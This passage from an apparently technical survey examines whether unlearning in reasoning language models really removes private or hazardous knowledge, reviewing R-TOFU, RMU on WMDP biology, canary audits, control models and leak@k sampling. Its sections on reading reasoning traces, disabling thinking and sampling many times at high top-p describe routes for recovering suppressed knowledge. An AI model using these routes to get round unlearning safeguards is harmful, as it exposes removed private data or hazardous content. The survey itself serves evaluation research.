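Only Answer IDK at 1% came close to removing the answers, and that result is based on 40 questions about two authors. At 5% it scored 0.772 on answers and 0.004 on traces, but at 10% it removed little from either. Training on the larger forget sets also used a learning rate one fifth as high, and Yoon and colleagues stopped each run before the model's general usefulness fell too far. Much of the table therefore describes models that had forgotten little.

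### Repeating the experiment

*CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) found that the model Yoon and colleagues had released for others to unlearn solved none of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, whereas the original DeepSeek model solved 62%. It scored 24% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, which is about what guessing would give. The training on invented authors had apparently ruined the model for most other purposes. A model in that state may recite its training traces by rote, and *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) observed that this one often reproduces them word for word.

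Li, Chen and Ding trained a replacement for the damaged starting model, and it kept its mathematical ability and most of its general knowledge. Answer IDK then scored 0.929 on answers and 0.255 on traces at 1%. At 10%, where the original experiment had failed to remove the answers, it scored 0.902 and 0.093. So the gap between answers and traces didn't depend on the damage to the original starting model. But Answer IDK also damaged the replacement, which then solved no GSM8K problems at any of the three sizes.

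The traces in these experiments were also artificial. GPT-4o wrote them, and the model learned them together with the facts. To test facts a model had learned in ordinary training, Li, Chen and Ding collected 260 questions about real public figures that the unmodified 8B DeepSeek model answered correctly in two rounds of sampling. They marked half for forgetting and applied the same methods.

Answer IDK cut accuracy on the forgotten half from 80% to 5%, but the traces' average leak grade, on the same 0-to-1 scale, only fell from 0.79 to 0.64. In a second model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 82% to 26%, while the leak grade only fell from 0.87 to 0.85. These results are better evidence than the R-TOFU result because the facts were real and the models had not first been trained on traces made up by GPT-4o.

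However, the models had mostly learned to refuse. On the questions they were supposed to keep answering, accuracy fell from 79% to 10% in the first model and from 78% to 30% in the second. A low score on forgotten facts is weaker evidence of forgetting when the model also declines to answer most other questions of the same kind.

### Whether the scoring creates the gap

Maccoby and Wang also criticised the forgetting scores, which count any difference from the original text as forgetting and so rate nonsense highly. One unlearned model produced little but full stops and commas, yet its output scored higher for forgetting than a clear, polite refusal on the two similarity measures for 96% of 400 questions. Refusals lose marks for sensible behaviour, such as restating the question or repeating the author's name.

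This probably doesn't explain why Answer IDK's traces scored so low. The clear refusals in Maccoby and Wang's comparison averaged 0.52 for difference in meaning and 0.77 for difference in wording, and the judge found almost no removed content in their traces. Putting those values into the formula for $F_{\text{trace}}$ gives about 0.7, so a harmless trace that only restates the question would score far above 0.082.

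The new scoring does change the picture for other methods. Maccoby and Wang had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide whether each answer stated the removed fact, and they graded traces with the original judge's instructions alone. They tested four methods that train on the traces, at three sizes of forget set on the 8B model and at one size on a 7B model. In all 16 cases, the traces scored as *more* forgotten than the answers. Gradient ascent at 1%, for example, got 0.375 on answers and 0.460 on traces. The two scales aren't quite comparable, since one is a share of answers and the other an average grade. But they give no sign that traces always leak more than answers do. (The choice of judge seems to matter little: GPT-4o agreed with Claude on 94 of 100 answers.)

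An experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests why. Their unlearning method trains on a safe trace followed by a refusal, and they tried leaving out each half. Supervising only the answers gave forgetting scores of 0.79 for answers and 0.14 for traces. Supervising only the traces gave 0.36 for answers and 0.60 for traces. (Their table swaps the labels for these two versions, but the labels in their text fit the numbers better.) Forgetting was mostly limited to the part the training covered. On this evidence, the large gap in R-TOFU comes from training on answers alone, and training on traces alone could leave more of the knowledge in the answers instead.

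### Hazardous knowledge after RMU

RMU disrupts activations on a whole subject rather than targeting answers in this way, so it might affect traces as well. Wang and colleagues applied it to the 8B DeepSeek model and to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The forget set consisted of biology articles, with no reasoning traces.

They then gave the models the WMDP questions and had o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, sort the reasoning traces into four classes. They gave o3-mini the question, the correct answer and the tested model's output. The examples in the table apply the classes to the question of when the Oskerby ferry sank.

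| Class | What the trace contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only repetition or irrelevant text | "Wait, no, the ferry, the question is, no" |
| 2 | A fact or inference relevant to the question or answer | "Steam ferries were common in harbour towns" |
| 3 | A correct reason to reject a wrong option | "There were no steam ferries in 1652" |
| 4 | Support for the right answer, stated or implied | "I think it went down in 1931" |

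Wang and colleagues count the last three classes as leaks. Their results for traces and final answers were as follows.

| | 8B, before | 8B, after RMU | 14B, before | 14B, after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that leak | 72.5% | 19.7% | 86.5% | 31.2% |
| Final answers that are correct | 61.8% | 30.7% | 75.7% | 30.6% |

RMU reduced the share of leaking traces by 73% in the smaller model and 64% in the larger, even though it was not trained on traces, while Answer IDK hardly changed the traces. The two studies are often cited together as evidence that unlearning fails to remove knowledge from the reasoning, but the effect is much larger in one than in the other.

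### A leaking trace is not a recovered answer

After RMU, about a fifth of the 8B model's reasoning traces and nearly a third of the 14B model's still leaked the unlearned content, but in most cases the model did not turn it into a correct answer. The final answers were right only about 31% of the time, not far above chance.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, the trace correctly picks option C and gives a sound reason, but the model then answers A. In another, the trace settles on B, which is also correct, and the model again answers A. Someone who could read these traces would get both questions right despite the model's wrong answers.

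The totals allow a rough estimate of how often a leaking trace ended in the right answer. Let $L$ be the share of traces that leak and $q$ the chance that a leaking trace leads to a correct answer, and suppose that the model guesses at random after all the others. The overall accuracy is then

$$A=Lq+0.25\,(1-L)$$

This gives a $q$ of about 76% before unlearning and 54% after for the 8B model, and 84% and 43% for the 14B model. If the model guesses a little better than chance after an uninformative trace, as it easily could on WMDP, the figures after unlearning would be lower. So relevant content in the trace may have helped the unlearned models somewhat, but it led to the right answer much less reliably than before unlearning.

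The near-chance accuracy is also lower than results from ordinary models would predict. Before unlearning, the 8B model scored 61.8%, which means it knew the answers to about 49% of the questions if its guesses were right a quarter of the time. If RMU had left all of those facts in the weights and only made them hard to retrieve, the unlearned model would have scored between 40% and 49% at the recovery rates that Calderon and colleagues found in ordinary models. It scored 30.7%. Either RMU damaged many of the facts themselves, or it interfered with the recall that thinking normally assists.

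R-TOFU's results need the same care. Answer IDK's low trace score means that the model wrote the fact in its reasoning, but not that reasoning recovered an answer the model would otherwise have failed to give, because the model then refused to answer. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) points out that a gap between trace and answer doesn't by itself prove that the weights still hold the fact.

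### What the judge counts as a leak

The second of the four classes is broad. The judge's instructions describe it as "additional factual or inferential knowledge relevant to the question or answer". The knowledge does not have to be hazardous or come from the forget set, so a sentence from a school biology textbook would qualify if it were relevant to the question.

Unlearning is meant to leave general biology knowledge intact. RMU's retain loss exists to protect it, and Wang and colleagues treat a fall in MMLU scores, which partly measure ordinary biology, as an unwanted side effect of unlearning. A perfectly unlearned model that kept this knowledge would still write many relevant facts about a virology question and would therefore fail this test. A model can pass every time only by writing nothing useful about biology, so the test may favour methods that leave the model incoherent.

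Wang and colleagues compare the unlearned models only with the originals, not with a control model that was never trained on the removed material, so it isn't clear how much of the 19.7% is general knowledge. The 19.7% also includes both traces that give the right option and traces that include a textbook fact, though the first kind is much more serious.

None of the classes obviously fits a trace that is relevant but false. If a model confidently argues for the wrong option, the judge has to classify the trace as uninformative or find something in it that counts as knowledge. This may partly explain why 27.5% of the 8B model's traces fell into the first class even before unlearning, when the model presumably wrote sensible things about most questions. The judge also knew the correct answer, which could make it more likely to see support for that answer in a vague passage.

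R-TOFU's judge has a narrower task, because it looks for one particular answer about an invented person. A model is unlikely to guess the name of a made-up prize from general knowledge. But this judge can miss leaks of other facts. In an example from Maccoby and Wang, an unlearned model is asked what inspired the invented author Kalkidan Abera to write about health, and its trace gives her nationality and the title of one of her books. A judge grading only whether the trace reveals her inspiration could miss both.

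### Who can read the trace

The harm a leaking trace does depends on who sees it. All the models in these experiments have open weights, so the developer can't hide the traces from anyone who runs the models. If a person asks for private details to be removed, and the model reasons its way to those details before answering "I don't know", the refusal doesn't protect that person. With hazardous knowledge, the worst traces are those in the fourth class, because a user can ignore the model's wrong answer and take the right one from the reasoning.

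Visible traces can also harm people by being wrong. After Maccoby and Wang applied gradient ascent and two related methods to the larger forget sets, more than 92% of the answers that didn't leak contained invented details. A reader who finds a claim about a real person in such a model's output can't easily tell whether it is a leaked fact or an invention.

If a company runs the model on its own servers and shows only the final answer, the user learns much less. For hazardous knowledge, that may be enough protection, as long as the answer doesn't draw on the trace. For private data, the company is still generating and perhaps storing the details it meant to remove, and its staff or anyone who breaks into its records could read them. Hiding the trace also works only if the answer stays suppressed. A user might get the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer, and Yoon and colleagues found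 that some models that seemed to have forgotten a fact stated it when made to answer without thinking.

A refusal can reveal information even when nobody sees the reasoning trace. Li, Chen and Ding warn that if a model always refuses questions about one person, an outsider can infer that the developer removed that person's data. Yoon and colleagues didn't test for membership inference, an attack that tries to establish whether particular text was in a model's training data. Zhou, Cong and colleagues (2026) have since proposed in *STaR* to run such tests on the reasoning traces as well as the answers.

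## Whether a leaking trace proves the knowledge is still stored

A gap between an unlearned model's trace and its answer is poor evidence about what the model stores. For example, a model might write "the ferry went down in 1931" in its trace and then answer "I don't know", which seems to show that the weights still hold the date and that unlearning only suppressed the answer. Li, Fan and Zhuang tested that inference in May 2026. They produced a model whose traces leaked more than its answers, then changed the trace without changing the weights. The results varied with the random seed, the text in the trace, and the rule their program used to separate trace from answer. A more direct test nevertheless suggested that these particular models had kept most of what the unlearning targeted.

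### How the gap arose

Li, Fan and Zhuang invented 60 authors and gave each one a biography of about 60 tokens, along with a canary, a distinctive phrase unlikely to occur in ordinary text. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, to restate an author's biography in its trace before answering. Then they applied NPO at four increasing strengths, computing the loss only on the answers.

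The test question supplies the first six words of the canary, such as "The Crimson Tide of Calabar was", and asks the model to complete the sentence. A program splits the output at the marker that closes the trace and searches each part for the whole canary, word for word. The gap is then

$$\Delta=\text{share of traces with the canary}-\text{share of answers with the canary}$$

The table gives the results for the first random seed. Its last two columns come from the trace-swapping experiment described below.

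| Unlearning | Traces | Answers | Gap | Answers after a neutral trace | Answers after an empty trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Weakest | 0.87 | 0.88 | −0.02 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Strongest | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

At the strongest setting, the gap was 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.35. The gap grew because the answer rate fell while the trace rate barely changed.

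Part of the leakage came from the experiment's design. The first round of training had taught the model to write the biography in its trace, and the unlearning loss didn't cover that text, as with Answer IDK in R-TOFU, so the trace rate was unlikely to fall much.

Training on the answers could still have damaged the traces, because the same weights produce both. Gradient ascent did damage them, and from the second setting on, the canary disappeared completely from both the traces and the answers, but this was probably due to the general collapse that gradient ascent tends to cause.

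Most of the gap comes from answers that stopped early. At the strongest NPO setting, 36 of the 60 outputs had the canary in both the trace and the answer, 14 had it only in the trace, and 10 had it in neither. In 12 of the 14, the model wrote out the author's biography in the trace, but its whole answer was the six words from the question that began the sentence.

Li, Fan and Zhuang also trained two other versions of the model, one on traces that all consisted of the bland sentence "I recall this author" and one on empty traces. Neither version showed a positive gap after unlearning, as we would expect if the gap came from the trained traces. But this evidence is weak. They unlearned the first version only at the weakest setting, where the original model had no gap either. The second version completed only 63% of the canaries even before unlearning, and about half of the traces it wrote weren't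 empty.

### Changing the trace but not the weights

In the main experiment, Li, Fan and Zhuang replaced the unlearned model's trace with a short one that didn't contain the canary. One replacement read "Completing a fact I know about", followed by the author's name. Another left out "I know", and a third was empty. The model then wrote its answer as usual.

At the strongest setting, the answer rate fell from 0.60 to 0.37 when either short sentence replaced the trace, and to 0.20 when the trace was left empty. Before unlearning, the same swaps had lowered the rate by at most 8 points. So the unlearned model gave many of its correct answers only when its own trace came first, perhaps because it could copy them from the trace.

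The fall from 0.60 to 0.37 equals the gap between traces and answers, but this is probably a coincidence, because at the two middle settings the swap lowered the answer rate by 0.27 while the gap was 0.12 and 0.17. The swap also doesn't isolate the effect of the canary, since it shortens the trace and changes its style. It affected the model's answers to ordinary questions too.

Li, Fan and Zhuang then repeated the training and unlearning with a second random seed. The gap at the strongest setting was similar, at 0.18. But swapping the trace now had the opposite effect. The model completed 68% of the canaries after its own trace, 100% after either short sentence and 98% after an empty trace.

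In the second model, the unlearning had removed almost nothing that this test could detect. One plausible explanation is that NPO lowered the probability of the answer in the context it trained on, which included the biography in the trace. The model may therefore have learned to withhold the answer only after writing such a trace. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the first seed.

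The two models had similar gaps, 0.23 and 0.18, but without its own trace one could complete 37% of the canaries and the other all of them.

### When the program can't find the end of the trace

In the same procedure on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, NPO had no measurable effect on the model's answers, which all contained the canary. But at least 60% of the model's outputs lacked the marker that closes the trace, compared with under 1% for the Qwen model.

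When the marker was missing, the program treated the trace as empty and the whole output as the answer. It therefore found the canary in only 8% of traces and reported a gap of −0.92. Li, Fan and Zhuang point out that treating the whole output as the trace instead gives a gap of +0.92 on the same text.

The model was stating the canary openly in every output, but neither rule shows this. The first makes the traces look almost free of leaks. The second makes the answers look almost free of leaks, and the traces seem to reveal a great deal of hidden knowledge.

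### Forced continuation

Li, Fan and Zhuang ran another test, which doesn't depend on what the model would write on its own. They gave the model the first six words of the canary and checked whether its most likely next token was correct. Then they supplied the correct token, whatever the model had predicted, and checked the next prediction. The score is the share of tokens the model predicted correctly.

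After the strongest unlearning, the first Qwen model still predicted 96% of the tokens following either short sentence and 90% of those following an empty trace. The second Qwen model and the Llama model scored above 99%.

This is compatible with the much lower answer rates, because a single error makes an exact match fail but counts as only one wrong token in forced continuation. Suppose the rest of a canary is 12 tokens long and the model gets the first token wrong by predicting that the text ends there. If it predicts the other 11 correctly once it is given the right first token, it scores 92%, although it would never have completed the sentence by itself. Sok and colleagues found something similar in ordinary models, which could often finish an answer that they couldn't start.

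The high scores suggest that the canary sentences were still in the weights, since a model that had lost them would be unlikely to predict nine tokens in ten. But there is no baseline from a model that never saw them, and such a model could predict some tokens from grammar alone and perhaps others from the six words. Li, Fan and Zhuang also didn't try shuffled openings or pair the sentences with the wrong authors, so they cautiously call the result a consistency check and don't treat it as evidence of storage.

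### What a leak can establish

How much a leaking trace proves also depends on which fact it reveals. In one trace, the model wrote that the invented novelist Zephyr Okonkwo was born in Lagos on March 7, 1952. The question contained neither detail, and the model could not have worked out the exact date by reasoning, so the date must have come from the weights.

Li, Fan and Zhuang suggest that such a trace may only be echoing a template from training. Even then, the model has stored the author's details in some form, because each author's template contains them. Their experiments do undermine the inference from the *gap* to a hidden memory that the model can't access when it answers. The gap also doesn't show how many facts survive, or whether the model could use them outside the passage it learned to recite.

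When a trace leaks a fact about the real world, this may not show that the model still stores the fact, because the model may have derived it. The judge that Li, Chen and Ding used wouldn't distinguish derivation from recall, because it was instructed to assess how far the trace "retains, reconstructs, or hints at" the removed fact.

The audit is also small, covering synthetic facts in two models, both trained to imitate R1, with one test question per author. It uses an older unlearning method that doesn't account for the traces, and even that method did considerable harm. The Qwen model's score on 60 general-knowledge questions fell from 72% to 47%, and it answered a question about the largest mammal with the name of an invented author. The audit can't show how often trace leakage is misleading in other studies, but one model with a misleading gap is enough to show that the gap isn't proof.

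### Unlearning also changes unrelated answers

The trace swap changes the context and keeps the weights fixed. Researchers have also done the reverse, changing the weights to test whether they store the information in a trace, but the results are hard to interpret for a similar reason.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tested whether a model's written reasoning matches what it uses internally. They had models reason through multiple-choice questions, used NPO to unlearn one step at a time, and asked each question again without reasoning. If unlearning any of the steps changed the answer, they counted the reasoning as faithful. They argued that deleting a step from the text can't settle whether the reasoning is faithful, because the model may retrieve the same information from its weights.

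An answer could also change because unlearning had disturbed the model in general. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues tested this with two controls on Llama 3 models in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026). In one, they unlearned an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead of the real step. In the other, they unlearned the real step with its words shuffled. The table shows how often the answer changed, averaged over four sets of questions.

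| Model size | Real step | Irrelevant sentence | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 67.6% | 45.6% | 51.0% |
| 8 billion weights | 36.3% | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| 70 billion weights | 22.8% | 20.9% | 20.4% |

Unlearning an irrelevant sentence had about 60% as much effect as unlearning the real step in the 8B model, and more than 90% as much in the 70B model. In the 70B model, the original measure therefore gave almost no information about the particular step.

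Tutek and colleagues had already checked for side effects. They chose training settings that left about 95% of answers to other questions unchanged, and scores on MMLU barely moved. But small disturbances add up when a change after any step counts. If each round of unlearning has a 5% chance of changing an unrelated answer, and the model's reasoning has five steps, the chance of at least one change is

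$$1-0.95^5\approx 23\%$$

This estimate is rough because it assumes that the five chances are independent, but it is close to the 22.1% that Mitsuhashi and colleagues measured for the 8B model. They also found that the effect of the controls grew with the number of steps.

Subtracting the control from the original score gives an imperfect measure of stored knowledge. Mitsuhashi and colleagues note that a model may be able to infer the original sentence from its shuffled words, so the control would also remove some of the relevant knowledge. Some irrelevant sentences may also change the weights more than others.

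Some of the fall in trace leakage that Wang and colleagues measured after RMU may also come from general disruption of the model's reasoning rather than the loss of hazardous knowledge. Unlearning an unrelated subject to the same degree would show how much of the fall comes from disruption.

### Comparing with a model that never learned the facts

None of these tests has an obvious passing score, so the results are hard to interpret without a comparison with a never-exposed control.

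Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons on a large scale in *OpenUnlearning*. They trained 30 small models with a set of facts about TOFU's invented authors and 30 without them, varying the wording and the training settings. They tested how well 12 measures separated the two groups. A measure scores 1 if it ranks every model with the facts above every model without them, and about 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

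Exact memorization, which is essentially forced continuation, scored 0.90, while simple word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one scored 0.79. Forced continuation is therefore a fairly good test of whether a model has learned the facts, but in about one pair in ten it ranks the model that never learned them above the one that did.

The never-exposed control also provides a target for successful forgetting. Dorna and colleagues combined four measures into a forgetting score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less sign of the facts. A model trained only on the other authors scored 0.31, because a model can still predict ordinary words and make reasonable guesses about an author it has never seen. One version of gradient ascent scored 0.97. A developer who aimed for 1 would prefer that version, even though it made the model behave much less like one that had never learned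 the facts.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found the same problem by comparing the probabilities that an unlearned model and a never-exposed model gave to each other's outputs. Several methods with nearly perfect scores on the usual tests failed this one, and many left the model further from the never-exposed model than it was before unlearning. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends also comparing the models' internal activations, since outputs can look right while recoverable traces of the forget set remain.

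Apart from the removed facts, a control has to match the unlearned model in everything, including its training on the test's format. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained the small model Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's authors. Its accuracy improved significantly on questions about the others, whom it had never encountered. The questions evidently contain patterns that help a model guess, so a control without similar practice would make an unlearned model seem to remember more than it does.

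It can also be difficult to ensure that a control is unexposed. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, identified passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Many of these had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others followed a simple pattern, such as counting. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced the figure to about 1%. A control built with the first filter would have made stored text look like something that any model could produce.

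### How to test the inference

A careful evaluator would first count how many raw outputs lack a closing marker. If more than a few do, the evaluator should report them separately, because any automatic rule for splitting them is arbitrary. Computing the gap under both rules takes no extra model runs and would have immediately revealed the problem with the Llama model.

The evaluator would then repeat the whole experiment with several seeds, including the training that comes before unlearning. Many researchers repeat only the unlearning. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, explain why that isn't enough. With $I$ separately trained models and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

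$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance from the original training and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the variance from unlearning. With only one trained model, more unlearning runs reduce only the second term. When Lanyon and colleagues tried five training seeds on TOFU, the results for gradient ascent covered nearly the full range of possible outcomes. Each 1B model took only about ten minutes to train, so training several is practical on this benchmark.

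The use of multiple seeds is still uneven. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports very consistent results over three seeds, but these varied the unlearning and not the earlier training. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) uses one seed and lists this as a limitation. The choice of seed seems to matter more the longer unlearning continues. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), results from four seeds were close for the first few steps and then steadily diverged.

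For each trained model, the next step is to replace the trace. A short neutral sentence and an empty trace are good first replacements. Filler as long as the original trace, like the repeated "Let me think." that Gekhman and colleagues used, would help separate the effect of length from that of content. The replacement must not supply information about the answers, which even a short text can easily do. Feng and colleagues optimised such a text on a model that had memorised the biology questions in WMDP. Putting it before the questions raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

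Finally, the evaluator would run every test on a control model that was never trained on the removed knowledge, using the same questions, replacement traces and judge. Leakage suggests that the knowledge is still stored only if it exceeds the control's, and with few test questions even that difference could be due to chance.

If the unlearned model clearly outscores the control both on forced continuation and when answering after a neutral trace, its weights almost certainly still hold some of the facts. If it outscores the control only in its own traces, the facts may remain mainly as passages it learned to recite in those traces. A model that matches the control on all of these tests may have lost the facts, or it may store them in a way the tests don't detect.

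## Longer thinking, no thinking, repeated sampling and added reasoning training

An unlearned model may state a fact in one setting but not in another. Users can turn its thinking off, let it think for longer or ask the same question many times, and anyone with the weights can train it further. In R-TOFU, turning thinking off sometimes made a knowledge gap look narrower. It should look wider if thinking helps a model retrieve whatever unlearning left in the weights.

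### Turning thinking off

Yoon and colleagues tested their unlearned models in three settings: with normal thinking, with a trace containing only a short ready-made remark that the question needs little thought, and with an empty trace. They measured how much each model's answers about two removed authors overlapped with the correct ones across successive epochs of unlearning (passes through the forget set).

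The overlap fell steadily for most methods with normal thinking. With a short or empty trace, it fell more slowly and could end up higher than with normal thinking, so a developer who tested only the normal setting would have overestimated how much the model had forgotten.

The clearest case was Direct IDK, which replaces both the reasoning trace and the answer in each forget example with "I don't know". By the fourth epoch, the model seemed to have forgotten everything when tested with its usual thinking, but with little or no thinking its answers still overlapped heavily with the correct ones.

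A likely explanation is that the model learned to refuse in its trace and then repeat the refusal in its answer. Direct IDK trains the model on questions paired with "I don't know" in both the trace and the answer. If the experimenter forces an empty trace, the first refusal never appears, and the model has to answer in a context that unlearning didn't cover. One of the two models that Li, Fan and Zhuang tested behaved similarly, completing more canaries after an empty trace than after its own. The other did the reverse, so the explanation can't cover every case.

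The overlap score may also exaggerate the effect. The model's answers scored 0.40 before it had learned anything about the invented authors, presumably because a wrong answer can repeat much of the question's wording. A refusal shares fewer words with the correct answer, so a model that switches from refusing to guessing wrongly would score higher without having recalled anything. Only scores well above 0.40 are evidence that a model has recovered a fact.

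A developer might also have stopped before the fourth epoch, because Direct IDK was far from complete forgetting in the main R-TOFU results. All of this evidence comes from one 8B model that was already damaged before unlearning began. The result is still a good reason to test with thinking both on and off. Zhou and colleagues have since proposed a score for how consistently a model forgets across the three settings.

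An empty reasoning trace made little difference to the models that Wang and colleagues unlearned with RMU. The table includes these models' scores on two math benchmarks, MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2024.

| | 8B, normal | 8B, empty block | 14B, normal | 14B, empty block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that leak | 19.71% | 18.85% | 31.18% | 27.49% |
| Correct WMDP answers | 30.71% | 30.75% | 30.64% | 30.75% |
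| MATH-500 | 86.40% | 86.00% | 72.85% | 72.20% |
| AIME 2024 | 26.00% | 23.33% | 33.30% | 30.00% |

A trace that is really empty can't leak anything, so the models must have gone on reasoning after the empty block. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation, saying that the block suppresses reasoning in mathematics and programming but works less well in subjects such as biology. Their mathematics scores cast doubt on even the first part of this, because a model that had stopped thinking would probably have lost much more than 3 points on AIME. The experiment mainly shows that an empty block may fail to turn thinking off, and it provides little evidence about what these models would do without thinking.

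The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Yoon and colleagues measured the answers, while Wang and colleagues mainly measured the reasoning. They also used different unlearning methods. The R-TOFU methods train on a fixed sequence of question, trace and answer, so changing the trace takes the model outside the format in which it learned to withhold the fact. RMU targets a whole subject, which stays the same when the trace is emptied, so emptying the trace should do less to undo RMU. A proper test would apply both kinds of unlearning to the same facts in the same model.

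### Thinking for longer

No published study appears to have varied the length of an unlearned model's reasoning trace over a wide range, for example by making the same model think for 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens and counting how many removed facts came back at each length. The R-TOFU experiment covers an empty trace, a single remark and whatever the model writes by default. Ordinary models give only a rough idea of what to expect. In one of them, meaningless filler helped recall most at about 2,048 tokens and less beyond that.

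The closest experiment varied the number of attempts and the number of rounds in each attempt. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made models forget 20 classic algorithms, one at a time, including Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network. They then set programming problems with a time limit meant to require the forgotten algorithm. The model could run code, submit a solution and, if it failed, read comments from a second copy of itself before trying again. It made 128 separate attempts for each algorithm.

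After unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which was trained to think, succeeded in 30.1% of attempts, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model of the same size that was not, succeeded in 6.6%. The thinking model also had a higher success rate before unlearning (80.7% against 38.0%), but it kept a larger share of that rate (37% against 17%). The two models differ in more than thinking, and each result comes from a single unlearning run, so thinking may not explain the whole difference.

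Extra rounds added very little. The number of algorithms a model recovered at least once usually stopped rising after two to five rounds. Across its 128 attempts, the thinking model found no new algorithms after the first round. Comments on failed solutions raised its success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, but it recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms with or without them. Without comments, the models wrote less in each round and sometimes gave up.

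Zhao and colleagues suggest that success depends on the direction a model takes at the start. A new attempt can start in a new direction, whereas later rounds of revision mostly refine the old one. If the same is true of removed facts, asking again would recover more than thinking for longer. But the finding may not carry over, because several rounds of revision aren't the same as one long trace, and a model can work out an algorithm but not an arbitrary date.

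### Asking the same question many times

Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Chatbots usually sample from the probable tokens instead, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose that an unlearned model usually says the Oskerby ferry sank in 1928, but says 1931 in 2% of samples. A greedy test would never show the right year. Over 100 independent samples, the chance of seeing it at least once is

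$$\text{pass@}100=1-(1-0.02)^{100}\approx 0.87$$

With 10 samples, it would be 18%.

This calculation applies to one question, and an average over many questions can be misleading. If a model always outputs 2 facts out of 100 and never outputs the other 98, its average is also 2% per sample, but 100 samples would recover only those 2 facts.

The user also has to recognise the right answer. If 2 out of 100 answers are 1931, that is of little use to someone who can't check the date. Repeated sampling is more dangerous when answers are easy to check, as with a password or a piece of code that the user can test.

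Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this effect on several benchmarks, using models that weren't trained to reason. They drew $n=200$ answers to each question. If $c$ of those answers leak, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them contains at least one leak is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The leak@k score is the average of this over all questions. Because the calculation treats each question separately, it avoids the problem with averages. The table shows some results on TOFU for a model with 1 billion weights. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and RULE is a method Reisizadeh and colleagues designed to resist repeated sampling.

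| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Never-exposed control | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

After NPO, the chance of a leak rises from 21% with one sample to 75% with 128. Most of this increase must come from guessing rather than a failure to forget, perhaps helped by a lenient scoring program, because the chance also rises to 62% for the control model, which was never trained on the authors.

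NPO's model seems to have kept some of the facts. Its lead over the control was 31% of the original model's lead with one sample and 47% with 128 samples, so repeated sampling brought out stored knowledge that a single answer mostly missed. BLUR-NPO's model scored below the control at every number of samples, so these results give no sign that it kept the facts.

RULE's near-zero scores are far below the control's, so the method has trained the model to avoid the right answers. Dorna and colleagues also found, using other measures, that a method can appear to make a model forget more while making it behave less like one that never learned the facts.

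One of their examples shows how easy it is to mistake a guess for retained knowledge. The question, about a news article, was which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. With greedy decoding, a model unlearned with NPO gave an irrelevant answer. The correct number, 669, did appear among 64 samples from that model, but it also appeared among 64 samples from a model retrained without the article.

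Leakage depended mainly on top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, taking only enough of them to reach a total probability of $p$. At $p=0.2$, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant as the number of samples grew, even when other settings allowed a lot of randomness. At $p=1$, it rose sharply with more samples. Sampling sometimes produces the first token of a removed answer, which greedy decoding would have passed over, and the model then assigns high probability to the rest of the answer. A company that hosts the model can keep $p$ low, but people who download the weights can choose their own settings.

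Repeated sampling recovered unlearned facts from larger models too. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, sampled five answers to each question and counted a fact as recovered if at least one was correct. The table gives the share of unlearned facts recovered by direct questions.

| Unlearning method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.4% | 18.0% | 82.6% |
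| NPO | 49.2% | 29.8% | 39.0% |
| RMU | 73.5% | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Task vector (subtracts the weight changes that come from learning the facts) | 32.6% | 15.9% | 32.5% |
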